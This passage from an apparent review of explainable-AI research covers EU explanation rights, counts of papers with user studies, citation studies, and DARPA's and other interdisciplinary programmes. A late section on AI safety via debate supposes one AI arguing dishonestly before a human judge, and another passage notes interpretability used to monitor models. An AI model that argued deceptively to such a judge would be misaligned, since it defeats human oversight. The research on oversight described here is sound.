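European law gives people some of the power that Ananny and Crawford found transparency alone does not provide. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

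The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. An agency that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

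The ruling requires an explanation to be both faithful and understandable to someone without technical training. "With one missed payment fewer, you would have got the loan" might well meet that standard, but Hempel's complete derivation would not. The ruling addresses two of Burrell's obstacles, since companies can't use secrecy as a blanket excuse and have to write for people who don't read code, but a court can't make a large network simple. A lender can rerun its network to find a counterfactual, but that won't by itself reveal the principles the network applied.

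The right also depends on enforcement. The customer had already won a ruling in Austria, but the authority responsible for enforcing it refused to act, saying the agency had disclosed enough.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organization bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many that assess creditworthiness. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must then explain the AI's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Act, as passed in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this right. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for those that assess credit.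 The proposal did not list Article 86 for postponement, but it did list the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the right depends on that classification.

The Dun & Bradstreet ruling concerns how a program used someone's data, which an engineer can find out by examining the program, whereas Article 86 concerns how an institution reached its decision. The same AI model could play no role in a loan decision, if the loan officer never opens its recommendation, or in effect make the decision, if she has two minutes per application and accepts every recommendation. To answer the applicant truthfully, the lender would have to know what its officers do with the recommendations. Lebovitz and colleagues needed ten months to learn this kind of thing in one hospital.

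## Counts of the research literature and surveys of researchers

Several groups have counted papers to find out how often researchers test explanations on people or use what psychologists know. Their estimates of the share of XAI papers that include a test on people range from under 1% to over 20%, mostly because the groups counted in different ways.

### Tests on people

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, started with 23 articles that researchers in the field had suggested for a workshop's reading list. They excluded one article, a review of psychology, and judged that 17 of the others were about explaining AI. Four of the 17 cited research on how people explain things, and a fifth built on it. Of the 17, four evaluated their explanations with data on human behaviour, ten did not, and three were reviews or position papers with nothing to evaluate.

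Five of the surveyed articles drew on social science and four tested explanations on people, but none did both. One of the four introduced LIME, a popular feature attribution method, whose inventors had run their own experiments on how people judge explanations. Miller and colleagues admired this work but thought that many researchers couldn't do the same and should start from existing social science. They called their survey only illustrative, and 17 articles are too few to represent a field.

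Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, read 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at 12 leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these papers, 22% included user studies. Only 23% of those, or about one in 20 of all the papers, tested the method with experts in the relevant field. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. That share fell over the period as numerical tests became more common, but the share with user studies stayed at about 20%.

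Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR between 2023 and 2025. Based on the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% tested faithfulness, and 11% formally defined what they meant by explaining or interpreting a model. 11% included a user study, and another 4% simulated one.

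Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that XAI researchers have been inventing methods before deciding what the methods should achieve. They consider the objection that theory also followed practice in deep learning. They reply that deep learning researchers could see from accuracy on shared tests which methods were better, while XAI has no comparable measure of progress. Haag's results support them, since no type of explanation clearly improved people's decisions more than the others.

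The lowest estimate comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, by Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025). With a librarian's help, they found 18,254 XAI papers in the Scopus database and searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation". They read the 253 papers that matched and found that 128, or 0.7% of the whole collection, included a study with people. Many of these studies were weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and some researchers only asked participants whether a method was explainable.

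### Why the estimates differ

| | Papers examined | How the researchers looked | Included a test on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 articles with something to evaluate | Read each article | 4 of 14 |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing a method | Read each paper | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 machine-learning papers | Asked a language model | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers in a database | Searched titles and abstracts, then read the matches | 0.7% |

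Suh and colleagues' figure is a lower bound. A paper matched only if its title or abstract contained a word such as "human" or "user" just before one of seven terms: experiment, test, trial, evaluation, validation, feedback or interview. The list omits "study", so an abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 200 participants" would not have matched. Many authors also describe their tests only in the body of the paper.

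Judging by the other counts, this search seems to have missed some papers with user studies. Nauta and colleagues' percentage amounts to about 69 such papers, and Moshkovitz and colleagues' to at least 65. The two samples cover different years, so together they contain more than the 128 that Suh and colleagues found in the whole database. Some of these papers may not be among the 18,254, because that search required phrases such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". A paper about an "interpretable image classifier" might use neither phrase.

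Suh and colleagues point out that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would include tests on people. This is a reasonable defence of their general conclusion, and 7% is not far below Moshkovitz and colleagues' 11%. But Suh and colleagues' title claims more than a search of abstracts can establish. They also write that none of the articles in Miller and colleagues' survey included empirical testing, although the survey's table shows that several did.

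The gap between 11% and 22% probably has more to do with which papers the researchers chose. Nauta and colleagues included only papers that introduced a method, which have something to test, and they covered a wider range of conferences. Moshkovitz and colleagues also ran their questions on papers from two of those conferences, CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language), in 2025. The model identified user studies in 19% and 20% of these papers, close to Nauta and colleagues' 22%, though the samples were small.

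The language model may also have made mistakes. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With 20 questions, that is about one check per question, too few to show how accurately the model identifies user studies. Because user studies are rare, even a low error rate would matter. If the model wrongly reported a user study in 5% of the papers without one, nearly half of the 11% would be false. Its figures for user studies were similar at all six meetings, between 9% and 11%, but a consistent error would also produce similar figures.

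All of these counts include papers that don't need a user study. For example, a proof that two attribution methods always agree is true regardless of how readers respond to it. Miller and colleagues say they don't want behavioural experiments in every paper, and that simpler tests are reasonable early on. Nauta and colleagues add that tests on users can favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over faithful ones. The most useful figure would be what share of the papers claiming that an explanation helps people also test that claim, but none of the four counts measured this.

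### User studies without psychology

Conferences on human-computer interaction publish more user studies than machine-learning conferences do. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) searched five years of papers from both kinds of conference and found 97 that tested explanations on people. The survey can't show what share of XAI papers include such tests, because it selected only papers that had them. But it could examine what the researchers who wrote those papers had read.

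Together, the 97 papers had more than 3,000 references. The works they cited most were mainly explanation methods, surveys of XAI and earlier user studies. Miller's review of social science was also among the most cited, but few of the references concerned human cognition. Rong and colleagues conclude that user studies in XAI use hardly any findings from the cognitive or social sciences.

The same separation appears in Miller and colleagues' article scores. Computer scientists can ask 200 people whether an explanation is satisfying without knowing about Rozenblit and Keil's work on the illusion of explanatory depth, which gives a reason to distrust the answers. Counting user studies therefore shows how often researchers ask people about explanations, but not whether they ask good questions.

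### A survey of people who use explanation methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026), one of the researchers, recalls wondering whether successful applications existed but were hidden inside companies or in other fields. The survey provided little evidence on this, because 24 of the 34 respondents worked at universities and only six in industry.

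Eighteen respondents chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented and 16 because it was popular, compared with ten who chose one because rigorous research supported it. Respondents could give more than one reason. Twenty wanted to increase trust, and three wanted to comply with regulations.

The survey also asked how they had checked that their explanations were correct. Again, they could choose several answers.

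| Check | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanation with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Ran basic checks suited to the problem | 13 |
| Used a numerical measure | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |
| Didn't check, but the explanation matched their expectations | 5 |
| Didn't check, and weren't sure it was correct | 3 |

The most common check mainly tested whether an explanation was plausible. Suppose a model detects pneumonia from a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. A doctor would say that a faithful explanation pointing to the label looked wrong, but would accept an unfaithful one pointing to the lungs. The five people who relied on their own expectations were also mainly testing plausibility.

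Fifteen respondents said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 15 had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Yet 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped moderately or significantly. They may have been right, since an engineer can find a bug by following a doubtful explanation. But people who had found explanations useful were probably more willing to answer a survey about them. Earlier research also found that some data scientists were enthusiastic about explanation tools they had misunderstood.

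Moshkovitz and colleagues left out nine other respondents who had used only models simple enough to understand directly. Seven of them said this had helped significantly, compared with 15 of the 34. Nine people are too few to prove much, and they may have had easier problems. Still, the result is what Rudin, a co-author of the paper and a long-standing advocate of such models, would have predicted.

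### Who writes together and who cites whom

The evidence so far suggests that computer scientists and social scientists have little contact, but Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, found that contact was growing. He collected about 5,200 XAI papers written through 2022 and assigned each author to the field in which that person had published most. Apart from a spike in 2016, the share of papers with authors from at least two fields rose over the years. Citations between fields also increased.

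This measure counts collaborators from every field equally, so a radiologist who supplies chest scans to a computer scientist adds as much to the trend as a psychologist who designs an experiment. Medicine had some of the fastest growth in Jacovi's collection, so the rise in joint authorship doesn't show that psychologists, sociologists or philosophers became more involved.

Citations show more directly which ideas spread between fields. Ten works received 32% of the citations to philosophy by computer scientists writing about XAI. Lipton's work on contrastive explanation came first, with 6.4%. Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 paper was among the top four, although Miller and colleagues had advised XAI researchers not to build on its account of explanation. Some researchers may have cited the paper to reject that account.

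Even this exaggerates the influence of philosophers. Jacovi took the field labels from a database that classifies Pearl's books on causation as philosophy, though Pearl is a computer scientist. Works titled *Causality* or *The Book of Why* received about 12% of the citations, more than a third of the top ten's total. The top ten also includes a paper by the psychologists Hilton and Slugoski.

Citations of law were even more concentrated. One article, *Accountable Algorithms*, received 44% of them, though the percentages imply only about 54 citations of law in total. Citations of psychology were spread much more widely, and the ten most cited works together received under 7%. Computer scientists may read psychology more broadly than philosophy, although at least two of those ten works are technical papers about neural networks that the database misclassified as psychology.

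Citation counts can also understate the influence of psychology and philosophy. The database classes Miller's review as computer science, so a researcher who learned about foils from it, and cited only that review, would not count as having cited either field. Researchers also don't always follow the advice in the works they cite. Of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues examined, 11 cited Miller, Howe and Sonenberg's call for more tests on people, and five of those 11 included no such test.

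Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, expanded Jacovi's collection to 20,604 papers by adding works connected to it by citation. They used a program to group papers that cited one another heavily into 435 research areas. Psychology, statistics and computer science had linked many of the areas between 2000 and 2010, so they treated these disciplines as the field's foundations. They then measured how often papers in newer areas cited papers in these older ones.

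Cunningham and Greene found limited borrowing, which varied by topic. Newer work on computer vision relied more on recent popular papers than on foundational ones. They also looked for pairs of areas that cited each other less than their similar content would suggest, and found one such gap between research on contrastive explanations and research on language. This gap is surprising because users of a language model can type the alternative they have in mind.

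Jacovi's findings are compatible with Cunningham and Greene's, because the share of papers that cross disciplines can rise while most new papers still mainly cite work in their own field. Low citation rates also make the fields look somewhat more separate than they are, since a growing field can absorb an older field's ideas through a single review without citing every paper the review covers.

Isolation can also be harmful. One of the most isolated areas, with 296 papers, was the diagnosis of COVID-19 from medical images. Cunningham and Greene cite a review of such systems that found none fit for clinical use, because of flaws in how researchers had applied machine learning. Better contact with specialists might have prevented some of these flaws, though a citation map can't prove that isolation caused them.

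### Whether XAI shields AI from criticism

*Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025), by researchers at the French data protection authority, analysed more than 16,000 publications to investigate why explainable AI (XAI) has produced so many methods and so little agreement. Nearly 60% of the 100 most cited XAI authors had published nothing on deep learning before they took up XAI. Of the 100 most cited authors in AI as a whole, only ten appeared in the XAI data, and only one had written any of the 100 most cited XAI publications. Literature reviews made up at least five times as large a share of publications in XAI as in comparable computer science topics.

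Berkouk and colleagues infer a division of labour in which leading researchers improve AI models while others, often from elsewhere in computer science or from medicine, respond to demands from regulators, users and the public. They propose that XAI works as a shield, absorbing criticism so that AI development can continue undisturbed. They present this as an unconfirmed hypothesis and don't accuse anyone of planning it. The hypothesis would explain why new methods keep appearing although the old ones have known faults, since each new demand requires a new response.

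The hypothesis fits the interviews in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, where none of the explanations described reached the people affected by the decisions. A company could therefore point to research on explanation without explaining anything to its customers. But the literature could look the same even if it shielded no one, because user studies are slow and expensive and the publishing system rewards new methods.

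It is also hard to know whether ten out of 100 is a small number. The most cited researchers in AI built their reputations on particular problems, and perhaps few of them work on robotics or speech recognition either. A comparison with other specialities would show whether these researchers avoid XAI in particular.

Mechanistic interpretability is a more serious problem for the hypothesis. If the core of the field left explaining AI to outsiders, the leading laboratories would have little reason to do it themselves, yet Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own interpretability teams. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders whose authors include Ilya Sutskever, who was on Hinton's ImageNet team, and Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model.

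The topic is also growing at the main conferences. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify XAI papers, and the table shows the share it classified as mainly about mechanistic interpretability.

| Conference | Earlier meeting | Following year |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS (2023, 2024) | 18% | 23% |
| ICML (2023, 2024) | 8% | 17% |
| ICLR (2024, 2025) | 20% | 30% |

These shares measure the interest of researchers, many of whom work at universities, rather than the laboratories' spending. How the laboratories use the results is better evidence. Anthropic uses interpretability methods to audit and monitor its models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders in 2025 and gave the method lower priority. A team whose work served only to reassure the public would have had little reason to publish disappointing results about a celebrated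 method.

A defender of the hypothesis could answer that a laboratory's own research can also protect it from criticism, since a company that employs a respected interpretability team can tell critics that it is working on the problem while it trains a larger model. The hypothesis concerns the effect of the research rather than anyone's motives, so sincere researchers and useful monitors don't refute it. But if both neglect of the topic and heavy investment in it count as support, the hypothesis predicts very little.

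The claim that leading AI researchers leave explanation to others is better supported when limited to explanations for loan applicants and patients. The laboratories' investment counts against only the broader claim, because mechanistic interpretability mostly serves engineers and safety researchers and its growth has not brought more tests on people. At each of the three conferences, the share of papers with user studies stayed level or fell slightly between the two meetings.

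To test whether explanations shield companies from scrutiny, researchers would need to look beyond publications, and regulators' files would be a sensible place to start. They could examine whether regulators relax other requirements when a company offers explanations, whether complaints fall when the explanations are uninformative, and how often a company delays or withdraws a system because of what an explanation revealed. Berkouk and colleagues, who work for a regulator, warn that companies help shape the standard for a good explanation long before any law adopts it.

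## Case histories of organised collaboration between the disciplines

Counts of papers and citations show that the disciplines have shared little, but they do not explain why. Researchers have suggested several causes. Studies with people are slow and expensive, and journals and conferences reward new methods. Psychologists often join a project after engineers have settled its design. Engineers borrow the names of theories without using their content, and social scientists publish criticism that no engineer can act on. A few funders have paid the disciplines to work together. This removes some of these obstacles but not others, so the funded projects offer a rough test of the suggested causes.

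### One team for psychology

The largest of these projects was DARPA's XAI programme. In August 2016, DARPA told prospective bidders that it expected to fund 8 to 12 teams to build explainable systems, at $800,000 to $2 million a year each, and one team to study the psychology of explanation (Gunning, 2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*).

Research in DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme ran from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes eleven developer teams. Each team built systems to help intelligence analysts sort through images, video and text, systems to help operators direct autonomous vehicles, or both. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

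The psychology team included Robert Hoffman of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, Gary Klein of the company MacroCognition and Shane Mueller of Michigan Technological University. Its fourth main member, William Clancey, was a computer scientist who had turned MYCIN's medical rules into a teaching program decades earlier. Clancey describes the team's task in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* as formulating psychological models of explanation and presenting them to AI researchers.

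DARPA's original plan was more ambitious. Gunning wanted the team to summarize existing theories, advise the developers and the evaluator, and then build a computational model that would predict how good and effective an explanation would be. A lender could use such a model to compare ten versions of a refusal letter in an afternoon without recruiting any readers.

Gunning scheduled the first computational model for two years into the programme, or about spring 2019. By then, Gunning and Aha's published schedule listed only a "theoretical model". In November 2020, *Development of a computational model of explanation to support Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mueller, 2020) presented a model that combined research on how people learn from feedback which cues predict an outcome with research describing what a learner knows at each stage. But this was a conference talk in the programme's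 last year, too late to guide most of the developers' work.

Psychologists are partly responsible for this. They had many theories of explanation, but turning them into a working model took most of the programme. DARPA also gave them less reason to hurry, because Gunning had told bidders that the government's evaluator would test the developers' systems but not the psychologists' model. In 2026, Shu and colleagues trained a predictor on thousands of human decisions. It does a version of that model's job for a single task, using data instead of theory.

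### Advice that arrived after the designs

Before DARPA chose who would build systems, bidders had to describe their machine-learning approach, their explanation interface and their plan for testing it. They therefore had to commit to all three before the psychology team had written anything.

| | Developers | Psychology team |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 2017 | Proposed models, interfaces and tests | Proposed how to summarize theories |
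| February 2018 | Were building their first systems | Finished the first literature review |
| Autumn 2018 | Began formal evaluations | Had helped to design the evaluation framework |
| February 2019 | Had results from the first evaluations | Added a section on testing explanations with people |

In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) expanded their earlier review with nearly 200 more references and a new section on how researchers had tested explanations on people. They considered this section particularly relevant to the programme's experiments, but the first round had already taken place.

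Most of the studies reviewed had fewer than 100 participants, few directly examined what people understood about the system, and many did not report what researchers told participants at the start. None included a comparison group that received deliberately bad explanations. Without one, researchers can't tell whether people benefited from an explanation's content or just from receiving an explanation. Langer's photocopier experiment raises the same question. Mueller and colleagues urged AI researchers to report their methods as fully as experimental psychologists do.

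Some psychology still reached the designs despite the schedule, because every developer team had to include specialists in human-computer interaction. A team at Oregon State University based its interface on a theory of how people forage for information. The Palo Alto Research Center used a cognitive model, and Rutgers University used *Bayesian teaching*, a method that selects the examples from which a learner is most likely to draw the right conclusion. Several developers got their psychology from colleagues on their own teams who had helped to write the original proposal. The programme also had 30 months left after the first evaluations began, which was enough time to revise a design, though perhaps not to start again.

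### Money for studies with people

If cost keeps researchers from testing explanations on people, a generous funder should be able to solve the problem, and DARPA largely did. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by Turek, the manager of DARPA's XAI programme, reports about 12,700 participants in the programme's user studies. That is an average of more than 1,100 for each developer team, in a field where most papers that introduce a method include no user study.

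DARPA also made the tests compulsory. Its evaluation framework required developers to compare people who used their system with explanations, with partial explanations and without explanations, as well as people who used a standard system that could not explain itself. They had to measure users' satisfaction, understanding, performance and appropriate trust. The developers still wanted to publish new methods, and DARPA had asked for "new or modified" machine-learning techniques. This is some evidence that rewards for novelty do less damage when a funder also requires testing. But there was no similar programme without the requirement to compare it with, and researchers who already liked user studies may have been keener to apply.

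About 10,800 of the participants in the funded studies worked through an experiment on their own, typically online, and only 1,900 took part in the more laborious kind of study, with a researcher guiding them. Yet Hoffman, Miller and colleagues argue in *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (2023) that interviews after an experiment are what help developers make sense of the performance figures. They also warn that results from non-experts doing simplified tasks may not carry over to real work.

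Turek's conclusions are mixed. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for the AI to help, which agrees with what Vasconcelos and colleagues later found with mazes. Turek also reports that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, though Bansal and colleagues had found the opposite tendency. Turek's slides give no effect sizes for this claim, so it can't outweigh the published experiments.

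A study can succeed without showing that an explanation is useful. For example, Rutgers and GE Healthcare built a system that explained its diagnosis of a collapsed lung by showing similar X-rays. Radiologists were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at identifying the condition. The examples may have taught them how the algorithm behaves, which matters for deciding when to rely on it. But a patient needs the radiologist to diagnose the lung correctly, and Buçinca and colleagues' experiments with meals showed that this is a different test from predicting the algorithm's answer.

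### Questionnaires for satisfaction and trust

The psychology team's most practical products were its measures, which *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) presents in a form any researcher can copy. Researchers who did not build the system are meant to use a checklist of seven yes-or-no questions to judge an explanation before users see it. On a similar scale, users rate how far they agree with seven statements, such as that an explanation has enough detail. Another scale measures trust with eight statements, which users rate from 1 to 5. These were adapted mostly from questionnaires that other researchers had already checked for consistency.

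These scales are quick to use, which also makes them easy to misuse. One of the trust statements is "I can count on it to be correct all the time." A loan officer whose AI is right in 80 cases out of 100 should disagree. If an explanation moves her answer from 2 to 5, her trust score rises because she has come to believe something false. The team insisted that good explanations should also produce justified mistrust, but a developer who reports only the average score will count her mistake as an improvement.

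The satisfaction scale has a similar weakness, because people can feel they understand a system when they don't. The team acknowledged this and recommended testing understanding separately. Researchers might ask people to predict what the system will do and explain why, draw a diagram of how it works, or find errors in a description of it. No single test is enough, since in one study the quality of people's diagrams did not match how well they predicted, and in another people ran a simulated factory process well while misunderstanding it.

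Such tests take time, because someone has to transcribe and code what people say. As a compromise, the team suggested examining the understanding of only 10 or 12 representative participants in depth. If those who understand the system better also perform better, later studies can measure performance alone. However, a relationship found in so small a group may be due to chance.

### What the developers took up

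As the programme was finishing, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) complained in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that psychological lessons "remain overshadowed by algorithm-centered approaches". They found it remarkable that most proposed systems gave everyone the same explanation, whatever the user knew or wanted.

Two years later, Hoffman, Miller and colleagues were more hopeful. They credited XAI researchers with adopting contrastive and counterfactual explanations, letting users give feedback to the system, and interviewing people about their reasoning. Researchers at Oregon State, for instance, showed people a recorded game between two software agents and paused it every few moves. Participants predicted an agent's next action, then watched it, described it and explained why they thought the agent had taken it. Both assessments come from the psychologists, who had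 a stake in how the collaboration was judged, and developers might remember it differently.

Developers also took up ideas in a simplified form. Many distinguished *local* explanations, of why a system made one decision, from *global* explanations, of how it works in general. The psychology team had meanwhile collected many cases of people receiving explanations of complex systems, and found that real explanations usually mix the two. People illustrate a general rule with an instance, or mention the rule while explaining the instance. A lender might say, "We refused you because of two missed payments, which count for more than income in our formula." A programmer who treats local and global explanations as separate products will probably put the reason for the refusal on one screen and the general rule on another.

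Contrastive explanation can become a slogan in the same way. Hoffman and colleagues point out that a contrast may help only people who already know how a system normally behaves. An applicant who doesn't know what a typical approved application looks like will learn little from hearing how hers differs from it.

The developers ignored some findings that would have been easy to use. Early systems in the programme always displayed their reasons, although people mainly want an explanation when something surprises them or when they are stuck. Lamia Alam, who worked with Mueller, found in a simulated medical diagnosis that explanations affected trust and satisfaction only at critical moments, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. An engineer can apply this finding by having the program offer an explanation whenever its answer changes.

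### Principles that are hard to build

Much of the team's other advice is harder to turn into software. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues list principles such as "Work matters", "Measurement matters" and "Context matters". These are probably true, but a programmer can't tell from them what code to write. Mueller and colleagues concede that some of the concepts they collected can't be acted on immediately. Hoffman and colleagues likewise describe their twelve principles as guidance, not meant to solve immediate design problems.

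The literature review was written as a compendium. It runs to more than 100 pages, plus a bibliography of about 60 more, and covers philosophy, psychology, linguistics, teamwork and the history of expert systems. Its size made it hard to use for an engineer who had to demonstrate a system in six months and needed to know which few findings applied to it.

The team's *Self-Explanation Scorecard* was more usable. It ranks the information a system offers by how much it helps people work out an explanation for themselves.

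| Level | What the system offers | An example from lending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | "Refused" |
| 2 | Features | A list of the inputs that counted most |
| 3 | Successes | Sound decisions from the past |
| 4 | Mechanisms | A general account of how the model works |
| 5 | The AI's reasoning | The rules or weights behind a decision |
| 6 | Failures | Good borrowers whom the model refused |
| 7 | Comparisons | A refused and an approved applicant side by side |
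| 8 | Diagnoses of failures | "The model counts postponed payments as missed" |

A developer who sees that a system stops at level 2 knows what to add next. The ranking also draws attention to failures. Salespeople seldom mention these, but a loan officer needs to know about them to judge when to overrule the AI. However, the order is mostly a reasoned guess. Mueller and colleagues suppose that higher levels are generally more helpful, without claiming this for any particular case.

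The team also had to correct its own theory. Gunning and Aha reproduce its early diagram, in which a user receives an explanation, understands the system better, and then performs better and trusts the system appropriately. The evaluator used this diagram to decide what to measure. *Measures for explainable AI* calls what appears to be the same diagram "deficient" as a psychological model. Hoffman and colleagues say it treats explaining as "spoon feeding", when people actively try to make sense of a system and revise their ideas as they use it.

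Hoffman and colleagues attribute the flawed model to the perspective of computer science, but Gunning and Aha credit it to the psychologists. A system that gave one explanation and then stopped was roughly what the diagram showed developers. The team recognised the problem while the programme was running, and slides by Hoffman (2019) contrast explaining as an interactive process with explanations as statements. By then, the developers had been at work for more than two years.

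### Explanation as something two people build

TRR 318, "Constructing Explainability", is a German research centre that brings together linguists, psychologists, sociologists and computer scientists at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld. The German Research Foundation began funding it in 2021. That year, in *Explanation as a Social Practice*, Katharina Rohlfing, Philipp Cimiano and colleagues argued that the person explaining and the person listening construct an explanation together. The centre started from this idea, which the DARPA team reached halfway through its work. In their account, the explainer watches for signs of understanding (*monitoring*) and adjusts the help she gives (*scaffolding*).

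If the refused applicant asks a bank clerk what a missed payment is, he realises that she hasn't understood the rest of his explanation and starts again from her bank statement. By asking, she has changed the explanation as much as he has. A letter can't change its explanation in response to a question, and neither could the photocopier that Suchman studied.

The centre's researchers have turned some of this theory into material that programmers can use. In 2022 Henning Wachsmuth and Milad Alshomary published a collection of 65 dialogues from a video series in which experts explain 13 topics, each to five people ranging from a child to a fellow expert. They labelled what each speaker was doing at each turn, such as testing what the listener already knew. Computer scientists can train a model on these labels without having to define what "context matters" means. Hendrik Buschmeier and colleagues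 distinguished two possible goals of explanation, *comprehension*, or knowing that something is so, and *enabledness*, or knowing how to do something. For example, a loan applicant could fully comprehend why the lender refused her without knowing how to get a loan.

None of this shows that people make better decisions with software that explains in dialogue. Experts in a video are also performing for an audience, and may explain more patiently than they would at work. However, the centre's work shows that social scientists can produce data as well as principles. Linguists and psychologists also helped frame the question from the start, so nobody had to fit their advice to a finished design.

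### Studying people before the machine is ready

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued that anyone who wants to train AI on human judgements has to know when those judgements are reliable. One proposal for supervising very capable systems was *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. Debate works only if people can usually tell the honest side from the dishonest one. Language models in 2019 could not argue well enough to test this, so Irving and Askell suggested studying the question before such systems existed, by having people play the debaters.

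Testing debate between people first reverses the usual order, in which engineers build a system and psychologists then find out what it does to people. If human judges can't pick out the truth when skilled people argue, engineers can learn this before spending years on machines that debate.

Researchers have tested whether hearing arguments for competing answers helps people answer questions about a text. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people limited time to answer difficult questions about a long text, along with written arguments for two of the possible answers. The arguments did not make them more accurate. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues tried longer debates between people who could read a story and quote from it, before a judge who could not read it. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from only one person, who argued for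 the wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that debates between language models also helped people, who answered questions of this kind correctly 88% of the time with the debates and 60% without them.

The first design failed, a later one worked better, and researchers tested the idea on people before testing it on machines, as one would hope from a collaboration with psychology. It is less clear how much Irving and Askell's appeal contributed, since Irving and others had proposed debate the year before and some of these experiments would probably have happened anyway. The results also come mainly from reading tests, where a quotation from the text can settle the question, but a loan officer has no passage to quote that shows whether someone will repay.

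The appeal to social scientists succeeded partly because it was specific. An experimenter could read the proposal and know who should argue, who should judge and what to count.

### Whether borrowed standards help

Other appeals are more general. Douglas belongs to an Australian working group, linked to the national science agency, CSIRO, that has explored since 2023 how to integrate the humanities and social sciences with AI development. Its first paper, by Iadine Chades and colleagues (2025), came out of discussions among 16 researchers and gives four reasons for integration: it can make AI projects more legitimate in society, help them have a meaningful impact, strengthen their credibility and build the abilities of everyone involved. In a second paper, Lucy Carter and colleagues (2025) reflect on the group's early activities and what an effective interdisciplinary group needs.

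Researchers who have never worked together may well need two years to learn each other's vocabulary. But the group's first two papers are about the collaboration itself, so they can't yet show that it produces better systems. Two of the four reasons, legitimacy and credibility, also carry a risk, because a company can gain both by putting a sociologist's name on a project without changing anything the sociologist objects to.

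Mussgnug (2026), in *Interdisciplinary research*, argues that borrowing standards from other fields can make matters worse. The argument begins with good advice from Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, who in 2021 urged AI developers to adopt the methods social scientists use to check whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to. For example, a health system might use the cost of a patient's past care to represent how much care she needs. But insurance affects what a hospital bills, so a model that predicts costs accurately can still misjudge need.

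Mussgnug describes how developers of educational software took up advice of this kind, partly to fix a fault and partly to make their field look respectable. They kept the parts they could reduce to a statistical test and often neglected harder questions, such as what learning is and whether a measure of it suits a particular classroom. They then used the tests without the teachers, professional rules and habits of criticism that had given them their purpose in educational research. A system could pass these tests and still encourage schools to keep pupils under surveillance.

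Mussgnug's deeper objection is to the assumption that AI developers stand outside education. Someone who builds a tool to assess pupils is doing educational assessment and should already be answerable to that field's standards. Presenting those standards as borrowed from another field implies that they are optional. It also strengthens the idea that applied AI is a separate field, which is what let developers ignore the standards before.

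The same could happen to the DARPA team's scales. The psychologists designed the satisfaction scale to accompany tests of understanding and performance, but a developer could copy only its seven questions into an online study, report an average of 4.2 and treat the psychological evaluation as complete.

Lending shows how Mussgnug's alternative would work. US lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit, whether they use a clerk, a formula or a neural network. Because this duty already binds lenders, nobody had to import it into machine learning, and a network's developers can't claim to be working in an area without established rules. Their customers will want a model that can supply the reasons.

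The alternative works less well for explanation in general, which doesn't belong to any one field. The same attribution method might serve a bank, a hospital and a factory, and a language model may answer questions about all three. Someone has to study what these explanations have in common, and will have to borrow from psychology to do it. Older fields' standards also aren't always good enough to adopt. An engineer who copied all of psychology's habits in 1990 would have copied some bad ones, as the field's small samples and failed replications show.

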